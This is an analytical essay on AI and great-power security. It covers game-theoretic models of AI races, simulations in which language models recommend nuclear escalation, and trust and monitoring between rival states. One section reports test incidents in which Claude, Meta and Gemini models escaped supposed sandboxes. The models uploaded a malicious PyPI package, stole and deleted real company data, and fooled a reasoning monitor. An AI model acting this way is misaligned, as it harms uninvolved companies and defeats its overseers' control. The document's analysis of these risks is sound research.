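AI can affect a crisis even if armed forces leave every decision to people. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but armed forces already use such models to advise human strategists. If the advice favours escalation, a crisis between two states that rely on it becomes more dangerous and R falls.

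In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced an intention, which did not have to match its action. Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum.

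Deadlines seem to have made a large difference. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, but the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The accidents in the games are also relevant to automated forces, because only the side that suffered one knew it was an accident, while the opponent saw just the action.

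The 95% figure in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) covers alerts, posturing and threats as well as nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) also found that models recommended nuclear threats more often than nuclear use, but both at much lower rates. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied which real country was making the decision, and asked for one course of action from a fixed list. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%.

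The results differ partly because Payne counts a game if a model crossed the threshold even once, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and the models faced an opponent that retaliated.

The benchmark's more worrying result is inconsistency. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

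The models also answered direct questions about arms control. GLM, a Chinese model, rejected cooperation in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, but the only options were to cooperate or not. In a small follow-up that added "none of the above", 14 of the 24 arms-control answers were "none of the above", and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. The original format probably made the models look more opposed to arms control than they were.

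In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four crisis exercises, including one on the United States, China and Taiwan. The students and all six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. They explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability, so a staff officer who judged the advice by its tone could easily miss the escalation.

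*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay from the London defence think tank RUSI, objects that abstract crises like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. The objection seems right about the exact rates, since no experiment described here tested what experienced officers do with a model's advice, and developers have since released newer models. The simulations are better evidence that a government can't assume a model will be cautious or give the same advice twice.

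*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion about states that each rely on their own model to make military decisions. No current method can verify that an advanced model will not escalate, so the paper argues that nobody could realistically enforce an agreement between two such states. This lowers C, because a promise of restraint is worth less if the models acting for a government might break it. The argument applies to promises about how a model will behave. States could still count drones, or keep models out of particular roles, without predicting what the models would do.

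### Systems that stray from their task

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. A testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

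Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic also tested a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

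Other developers had similar failures. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had got onto the internet during a test, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes a statement from Meta that the model exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Google's Gemini hacked three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

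These were tests, and serious cases were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them probably unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe. But a model used by a military hacking unit would operate under much the same conditions, with an offensive task, no commercial safeguards and incomplete information about whose systems it was in.

A stray attack lowers T and R for the state that owns the system, because that state faces the retaliation or the diplomatic damage. If the attack hits the rival, the rival's S falls too. The size of these losses depends on how often the systems fail, and the drop from 80% to 30% suggests that the failure rate can change within a few model generations. If a government expects its engineers to fix the problem soon, stray attacks give it less reason to sign a long agreement.

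### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argued in 1978 that two variables determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, which he judged partly by whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If offence has the advantage, T rises and S falls, because a state that arms first can win and one that waits may not recover. The second is whether the weapons that protect a state look different from those that threaten its neighbours. If they do, a state can make itself safer without alarming anyone, and it can learn something about a rival's intentions from what the rival buys.

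**Autonomous drones** probably favour the defender on land more often than not. An attacker has to leave cover and move, which exposes its vehicles, though drones can also destroy the defender's guns and open the way for an advance. Observers can tell some types apart. A short-range drone that intercepts other drones threatens nobody's territory, while a long-range one that picks its own targets might. But observers can't see whether a drone is autonomous, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into one that needs no pilot. Limits on range or numbers would therefore be easier to trust than limits on autonomy. Fearon adds that invading a nuclear-armed state is dangerous even with swarms of AI-enabled drones. This danger puts a floor under that state's S, which a country without nuclear weapons lacks.

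Cyber tools do worse on the second variable, because a program that finds software flaws can be used to repair or exploit them, and nothing about the program shows which use is intended. Fearon expects that a leap in AI's ability to attack would bring a similar leap in its ability to find and close off attacks, so the net effect on the balance between offence and defence is unclear when states are equally capable. When they are unequal, the state with better AI gains in both attack and defence, which raises T and lowers S. A government has a strong reason to keep the best model for finding flaws, because giving it up would also mean giving up the best way to repair its own systems.

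General-purpose planning models are even harder to classify as offensive or defensive, because the same model can schedule trucks for an invasion of an island, for the island's defence or for a supermarket chain. Their effect on the offence-defence balance depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from better coordination, which nobody has measured. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House collection, propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" whose standards would make military systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. That could help inspectors, but Jervis's variable is whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. A planning model with a military watermark could still serve either purpose, so a rival would have to assume it was for attack.

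### Fear of a decisive advantage

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage may want to stop it by force. Mueller's definition of preventive attacks includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes. The targets could be data centres, chip plants, power supplies or the researchers themselves.

If a leading state believes its rival would attack, T falls, because racing alone now risks war. R also falls, since either racer might strike the other. S rises a little for the state behind, because it could attack instead of submitting, though attacking would do it great harm. In principle, these changes favour restraint. But restraint removes the motive for an attack only if the rival believes the restraint is real, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible when a state cannot credibly commit to not using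 AGI for domination.

The threat may also be too weak to lower T by much. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Mueller notes that China might not want to attack at all. It could let American companies reach AGI first, then copy or steal the results and try to put them to better use.

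*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out variables that affect the danger of such an attack. The newsletter Import AI (2025) concludes from the paper that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. A leader who comes to believe in it may take the shared danger more seriously, which lowers R as that leader sees it. The same belief makes a rival's lead more frightening, which lowers S. Briefing governments on what AI can do could therefore push them towards an agreement or an attack.

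*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States give priority to avoiding a strategic disaster, whatever course the race takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled military capabilities. This raises the payoff S. A state that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less need to race or to strike first, and it can make these preparations without an agreement with any other state.

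### When the restrained army loses

Restraint also means giving up military benefits. AI may give commanders earlier warning, help them hit targets with fewer civilian deaths and let them control their own forces more closely. Sarah Kreps, who thinks a faster race to AGI could be stabilising, sees AGI as a "cognitive infrastructure" that could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. If these benefits outweighed the dangers, the game would be a fairly benign deadlock. Even Brundage, who regards the speed of the race as the main danger, expects the disadvantages of being more cautious than other states to become intolerable.

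The disadvantages of restraint are easiest to see on the battlefield. An army that waits for a person to confirm every strike may lose to one that does not, and its safer conduct won't make up for the defeat. In targeting, drone combat, logistics and intelligence analysis, the harm usually falls mainly on the loser, so T is high and S is low. Some limits could still leave both sides better off, but a state would want strong evidence of the other side's compliance before accepting them.

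The harm is much more likely to reach both sides when AI can launch nuclear weapons, retaliate automatically or spread through networks beyond its target. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. Brundage sees a similar common interest in protecting nuclear command systems from hackers. The United States or China might occasionally want to break into the other's systems, but on the whole each would rather the other's were secure. A government that finds an intruder in its launch network may conclude that it has to use its weapons before they are disabled.

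## How great must the shared danger be before restraint pays?

A catastrophe that would harm both sides gives each a reason to hold back, but a government will weigh that reason against what it hopes to win. Under simple assumptions, one line of algebra gives the probability of catastrophe above which restraint is the better choice.

### The break-even chance of catastrophe

Suppose two states have agreed to hold back and one of them is thinking of breaking the agreement. Keeping the present balance of power is worth 1 to it. Winning a race is worth v, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is also worth 0. The race ends in catastrophe with probability p. If it doesn't, the state that raced first wins with probability q. Racing is then worth (1 − p)qv on average and restraint is worth 1, so restraint pays when

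p > 1 − 1/(qv).

With v = 1.5 and q = 0.75, the break-even point is 1 − 1/1.125, or about 11%. In the payoffs used so far, C is 1 and T is (1 − p)qv, so when p rises above this point, T falls below C and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) uses the same inequality to examine whether states would keep an agreement that special AI chips verify or enforce. With p at 10% and v at 1.5, the agreement holds as long as the state that breaks it first has less than a 74% chance of winning (q). This is almost the same point as a p of 11% and a q of 75%.

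Both of their inputs are judgements. Winning would be worth between 2 and 10 times the status quo if states valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount, but little more than the status quo if they cared mainly about keeping what they have. Aarne and Petrie choose 1.5 times as a compromise. For p, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because the researchers were allowing for possible coordination between states, and probably weren't counting a great-power war caused by competition over AI.

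The result is much more sensitive to v than to anything else:

| Value of winning (v) | Break-even p if q = 0.5 | If q = 0.75 | If q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 0 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 87% | 90% |

A government that would be content with security will hold back if the shared danger is modest, and sometimes even if there is none. But a government that values world dominance at five times the status quo will race even when the danger is so high that most people would think it insane to accept.

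The last column corrects an error in Aarne and Petrie, who write that cooperation is stable for any q once p exceeds 1/v. Their inequality gives 1 − 1/v, which is 33% at v = 1.5, not 67%. They also point out that a state certain to win could spend part of its lead on safety, which would lower p and make racing attractive again. So p and q aren't independent, and the last column makes agreements look somewhat more stable than they are.

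The break-even point also depends on scoring both losing the race and catastrophe as 0. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.4 and catastrophe stays at 0, the break-even point in the main example rises from 11% to 18%. If losing stays at 0 but catastrophe is worth −1, it falls to 6%. The set-up also assumes that restraint carries no risk of catastrophe. If an agreement still leaves a 5% risk, restraint is the better choice only when the risk from racing is above about 16%.

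### The danger that a state's own racing adds

So far, the question has been whether restraint is a state's best response to a rival's restraint. If the rival is already racing, the danger must be greater for restraint to be the best response, and a different part of the danger matters.

Gan's model of a pause shows the difference. It assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both states pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Survival is worth 1 to each state. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the states split equally unless one races alone and takes it all. Active development subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A state that races alone has an 80% chance of getting the full 5, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, which is T in the running example.

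Now raise the chance of catastrophe with one racer and leave everything else as it was. T drops below C, which is 2.5, once that chance passes 34%. Restraint is then the best response to restraint, but it still isn't the best response to racing. For that, R has to drop below S. With the one-racer risk back at 20%, this happens only if the risk with two racers passes 53%. (Danger on that scale would also weaken a threat to restart the race after a rival cheats, since the state making the threat would do better not to carry it out.)

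Against a rival that is already racing, then, only the danger added by a state's own racing counts, as in the RAND model.

Roussel and colleagues turn the problem round. They fix the risk from racing at 15% and ask how bad the catastrophe must be, measured against the gain from winning safely. A state that pauses in their model is still in the contest, but it moves more slowly and causes no catastrophe if it wins. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

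| Case | Chance of winning by racing alone | Harm needed to pause if the rival pauses | Harm needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30%, low uncertainty | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, the states are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does, when losing control is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. At lower ratios they race, and at higher ratios each pauses whatever the other does. Moderate uncertainty about the technology makes restraint considerably more attractive because sprinting then gives a state less of an advantage.

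Someone who thinks loss of control means extinction may easily reach a figure of 8.9, while a government that takes it to mean a severe but recoverable disaster may not reach even 1.6.

### Rivals that choose how much risk to take

The states described above face a fixed danger, which they can only accept or avoid. Models in which rivals choose their own level of risk go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Later models of AI competition, including that of Roussel and colleagues, build on that paper.

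Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

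If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), each chooses a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Both teams choose full safety if enmity is half that or less, meaning that they consider a disaster at least twice as bad as a rival's success. With five teams, the disaster must be at least five times as bad.

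A larger μ also makes the race safer, because a team gains less by cutting corners when skill counts for more. Surprisingly, more information can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team example with full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, and it is also two thirds if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues leave out agreements, though, and the teams in their model can't respond to each other's safety level during the race. Information that lets a state see whether its rival is being careful could well make the race safer.

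### Racing and pacing over time

Real rivals can also speed up or slow down. Fudenberg and Koh model this with two firms, each of which chooses any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) at every moment.

1. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Pausing keeps capability where it is, and a firm can start again whenever it likes.
2. A safety threshold marks the capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
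3. As long as the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once it is above, both firms face the same hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster arrives. The hazard never falls as the distance above the threshold grows, and it may rise.
4. Disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α for each unit of capability it adds and shrinks at rate β for each unit its rival adds. Since α is larger than β, both get richer if they advance together.

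Firms that pace keep to the threshold. If one of them is behind, it races until it catches up, while the leader chooses when to stop and wait. Once both are at the threshold, they move at speed g.

The hazard during a race can change as the firms pull away from the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh boil it down to an "effective hazard". This is the constant rate that would make a race starting from the threshold worth exactly as much. Their main theorem compares it with two cutoffs:

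| Effective hazard | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing. Level firms never keep to the threshold for good |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing. Racing at all times no longer is |

The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. The threat of a future race can also support pacing, and hidden progress makes pacing harder, but analyzing either effect requires a fuller account of how rivals respond to each other.

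A firm that races instead of pacing gains 1 − g in extra speed. If both firms race, the extra growth in each one's profits is only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of its own. This is the lower cutoff, and if the hazard is below it, both firms are better off racing and have no reason to cooperate. A firm whose rival will race anyway gives up the full (1 − g)α by slowing down alone, so it will slow down only if the hazard is above that amount, the upper cutoff. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the more a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits, the wider the range of hazards in which pacing and racing are both possible.

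### Why slowing down alone can fail

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. Fudenberg and Koh choose a hazard that gives an effective rate of 0.9, between the two cutoffs. The discount rate, which measures how fast future profits lose value, is 3.

These numbers are rates, not probabilities, and the unit of time is arbitrary. If the discount rate of 3 stands for 6% a year, the cutoffs are 1% and 2% a year and the effective hazard is 1.8% a year.

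At the threshold, two level firms get 0.400 per unit of current profit if they pace forever and 0.345 if they race forever, so pacing is better for both.

Suppose one firm is slightly ahead, with a capability of 0.20, exactly at the threshold, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader races, it gets 0.3448 per unit of its current profit. If it instead slows to the speed of the threshold while the rival keeps racing, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. Until then there is no danger, and the leader's profit stays flat because its own slower progress exactly offsets the damage from the rival's. But the rival keeps racing after it draws level, so the leader has to start racing again, now without its lead. Slowing first is therefore worth 0.3396 to the leader, less than racing from the start.

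If the rival had also slowed down once it caught up, the same slowdown would have been worth about 0.370. Whether the leader benefits from slowing down therefore depends on what its rival does afterwards, even though the danger is the same in both cases. A government that correctly believes every warning about AI can still be right to race against a rival that will never slow down.

Once the effective hazard exceeds the upper cutoff of 1.0, however, a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival races throughout, because a period without danger is worth more than the lead it gives up. A leader at the threshold sets the danger for both, so its restraint keeps everyone safe until the rival catches up. But if two firms are level and one pauses while the other races on, the danger is as great as if both had raced.

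### What makes pacing easier to sustain

A higher hazard favours pacing for the obvious reason. Two other influences are less obvious.

Faster safety progress reduces what a state gives up by pacing. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 anywhere above the threshold, and g rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, so pacing is now the only equilibrium at 0.9. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racers move beyond the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each further step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the last, in which case the smaller sacrifice from pacing matters at least as much as the reduced danger. Still, when the hazard rises in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even with g very close to 1, so generous government funding for safety research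 helps but may not prevent a race.

Patience favors restraint if the hazard grows during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the high hazards that come late. If the hazard is constant, patience does not change the cutoffs.

A pause can also come too late to be worthwhile. Capabilities already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so firms far above it would have to wait a long time, in danger and without growth, for safety to catch up. Firms far enough above the threshold do better to keep racing, even in the pacing equilibrium.

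Fudenberg and Koh's tentative extension from firms to the United States and China isn't straightforward, because the assumption that α exceeds β by a fair margin suits two companies in a growing market better than two military rivals. Most of what one rival gains may be what the other loses, so β could be close to α. The lower cutoff would then be close to zero, and even a slight danger would make pacing an equilibrium, because a race would leave neither side much better off. Such rivals would nearly always have a deal worth making. But the upper cutoff wouldn't change, so they could still easily fail to reach one.

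### Delay has to buy safety

Safety improves by itself in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If it doesn't, slowing down may achieve nothing, however great the danger.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI labs that develop dangerous systems while safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the assumed rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down allows more time for this research, but it also exposes a lab to the danger at each level for longer. If safety research yields nothing, slowing down only adds exposure, so neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would do it.

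The useful measure is therefore how much danger one more month of delay removes. Labs that follow a common rule accept another month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset what they lose by waiting. Two racing labs need a reduction of 5 points, twenty times as much. A lab that slows alone removes only its own half of the danger, which doubles the requirement to 0.5 points. The other 4.5 points are needed because each month a lab delays alone lowers its odds of winning the commercial prize.

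In Gan's scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Two racing labs take about 28 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 53% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. The inputs are illustrative, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that three labs would race at full speed. But if states resemble the labs, a treaty that makes winning less valuable could do more to slow them than another report on the dangers.

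### A distant danger and an imminent defeat

A government could accept all these calculations and still race, reasoning that the catastrophe is speculative and perhaps decades away, while a rival's victory would be obvious and might come within a few years.

Uncertainty alone doesn't support this. If a government gives equal weight to advisers who put the risk at 1% and advisers who put it at 25%, its working estimate is 13%, which is above the 11% threshold in the first example. The government would have to show that the high estimates deserve little weight, and the evidence on that is inconclusive. Roussel and colleagues cite the same large survey of researchers as Aarne and Petrie, and report that between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. Roussel and colleagues take 15% as a reasonable figure from this and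 an earlier survey, while Aarne and Petrie use 10%. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and most predate the current generation of AI systems.

A better argument is that the catastrophe may be far off. If it would come twenty years after the victory, and the government discounts the future at 5% a year, the winner enjoys nearly two thirds of the prize's value before anything goes wrong. The break-even chance of catastrophe then rises from 11% to about 30%. Elected officials may not look even that far ahead. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each country as a single rational actor, whereas a governing party in the United States also has to think about the four-year presidential cycle.

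But it is hard to construct a scenario in which defeat is close and catastrophe is distant. A rival can impose its will within a few years only if its AI is already extraordinarily powerful, and losing control of such a system would be catastrophic. In Gan's scenario, the dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed, with three quarters of the danger in the last three months. If AI develops slowly, catastrophe may be decades away, but so is defeat, and a state that falls behind has time to catch up.

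Racing also brings familiar, near-term dangers. Besides loss of control, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies the risks of losing the race and starting a war. At most one side can win, so a state that races to avoid defeat may still lose. AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could enter a confrontation each believing it was the stronger. These risks belong in the calculation alongside p, and a short-sighted government has as much reason to care about them as a patient one.

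The more troublesome case is a government that takes the danger very seriously but trusts only itself to handle it. The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which a shared danger does not affect the decision to deploy first, has a variant for this case. If a state thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, it has an additional reason to go first, equal to the harm of a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. In the earlier example, with a prize of 10, a cost of 1 and harm of 100, going first was worth 4 more than going second when both systems had an even chance of being safe. If the state puts its own chances at 60% and its rival's at 50%, going first is worth 15 more. If the harm is 200, it is worth 25 more. Both states can believe that their own system is safer, though at least one of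 them must be wrong.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also explains why a large danger can restrain states in the RAND model but not in the paper's own model. The RAND model describes states deciding whether to start a race, while the paper's model describes a race already well under way. The same danger can keep states from starting a race yet have no effect once the race is well under way, so a government that waits until the danger is undeniable to propose limits may find that they no longer serve its interest.

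## How much must rivals trust each other?

A shared danger can make it best for a state to hold back if its rival does, but the state still has to judge whether its rival will. Trust here means the probability p that a state assigns to its rival holding back. A government may therefore trust an enemy that has good reasons to hold back more than a well-meaning neighbour that is likely to panic.

### The threshold in a stag hunt

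A state that restrains gets C with probability p and S otherwise. If it races, it gets T with probability p and R otherwise. Restraint is at least as good when

pC + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)R,

which rearranges to

p ≥ (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S)).

Here C − T is what a state loses by racing against a restrained rival, and R − S is what it loses by restraining against a racing one. In the stag hunt used earlier (C = 3.2, T = 2.5, R = 1.0, S = 0.6), the threshold is 0.4/1.1, or about 36%. Restraint can therefore be a state's better choice even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

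The threshold depends heavily on S, the payoff from falling behind. If falling behind would be a disaster, with S at −2 instead of 0.6, the state would still prefer to match its rival's restraint, but it would need to be at least 81% sure of that restraint before holding back itself.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, because racing is the dominant strategy. In the running example its average advantage is 0.4 + 0.3p, so more trust even makes racing more attractive, since a trusted rival is easier to exploit. (Putting that example's payoffs into the formula gives −1.33, which is meaningless, because the formula holds only when C exceeds T.)

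### Monitoring in place of trust

Monitoring can change the payoffs. Suppose each state has a chance d of catching a lone racer in time, in which case both get R, as in Gan's model. Otherwise T and S stand. Leaving aside what monitoring costs, racing alone is now worth 3.2 − 2.2d and restraint alone 0.6 + 0.4d. With those values in place of T and S, the threshold becomes

p ≥ 0.4(1 − d) / (1.8d − 0.3),

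provided that d is above about 32%. Below that, racing alone still pays better than mutual restraint.

| Chance of timely detection (d) | Value of racing alone | Value of restraint alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.54 | 0.72 | No amount is enough |
| 0.4 | 2.32 | 0.76 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 0.92 | 7% |

The percentages are only illustrative because they depend on the payoffs Gan assumed. The pattern is more general. Weak monitoring does not reduce the trust rivals need, but just past the point where monitoring starts to work, a small improvement reduces that trust a great deal.

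Monitoring also has to be mutual. If only one state is watched, racing is still the other's dominant strategy, and the watched state can work that out. Each government therefore has an interest in letting its rival watch it, because its promises aren't believable if nobody can catch it breaking them. Mutual monitoring lowers the trust each side needs and gives each side better grounds for trust, since the rival is less tempted to cheat.

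### How a distrusted state can reassure its rival

A state whose trust in its rival falls short of the threshold might still learn from what the rival does. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other by sending costly signals that untrustworthy states would not send. This is possible if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will.

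Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model and tested it in a laboratory. A benign state is in a stag hunt. It gets 2 if both states cooperate, 1 if it races while the other cooperates, 0 if both race, and −1 if it cooperates while the other races. A hostile state would rather exploit a cooperative partner, so its first two payoffs are swapped, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. Kydd defines trust as the chance, t, that the other is benign. In a single round, the chance that the other cooperates, p, can't be higher than t, because a hostile state always races. It can be lower, because a benign state may race out of fear.

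If the states met only once, a benign state would need to be at least 50% confident that the other was benign to cooperate. Kydd lets them meet twice, first over a smaller issue and then over the main one, and multiplies all the first-round payoffs by a weight, α. A hostile state would like to behave well in the first round and cheat in the second, and whether it does so depends on α.

- If a hostile state cheats at once, it gains 2α from a benign partner and nothing later. If it fakes goodwill, it gets α now and 2 later from a benign partner, but loses α to a hostile one. Cheating at once is better when α is at least 2t.
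- If a benign state cooperates, it gets 2α now and 2 later from a benign partner, but loses α to a hostile one. If it refuses, it gets α from a benign partner, which then takes it for hostile and stops cooperating. Cooperation is better when α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t), for t below one half.

With initial trust of 20%, the smaller issue must have between 40% and 67% of the weight of the main one. With trust of 10%, the range is 20% to 25%. The range never disappears, which is why Kydd concludes that benign states can always find a suitable signal, however deep their mistrust. But it becomes so narrow that two very suspicious governments would need some luck to choose an issue within it.

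The experiments partly support this. Yoder and Haynes found that moderate stakes worked best, as the model predicts, but players cooperated much less often than predicted. Even the best signals left players with considerable doubt, and low initial trust made cooperation harder, although in theory smaller first stakes should have compensated for it. Foreign ministries may behave differently from laboratory volunteers, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be less suspicious.

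Mikhail Gorbachev gave signals of this kind in the late 1980s through a series of steps, many of them unilateral, to pull the Soviet Union back from Europe. An expansionist leader would not have taken those steps, and they eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers in the West.

### Which gestures on AI cost enough?

The same test applies to AI: would a government planning a breakout make this gesture too?

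Most official statements are weak evidence that a rival can be trusted. At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to use President Trump's preferred label for AI, "super intelligence", according to the White House account in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Beijing's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the term, as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports. China gave up nothing by agreeing to it. President Xi also said at the summit that AI must always remain under human control, but a government bent on winning the race would say so too.

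According to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Beijing sees American calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back and has dismissed some of the warnings about AI as "fearmongering". The United States would make the same appeal if it wanted only to hold China back, so it would have to visibly slow down itself to give Beijing any evidence of its intentions.

Other gestures look like sacrifices but benefit the country that makes them. Chinese companies release leading models for anyone to run, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke note in The Wire China (2025) that China gains goodwill and a worldwide community of developers in return. Similarly, if Washington relaxed its limits on chip sales, Beijing could see that as commercial strategy. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes the Trump administration as wanting as much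 of the world as possible to run American models on American hardware.

The slowdowns that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in September 2026 are harder to dismiss, since a company that slows down gives up ground to its competitors. But they are evidence only about those two companies. The US government did not order the slowdowns, and Trump was playing down the need to slow AI that same month.

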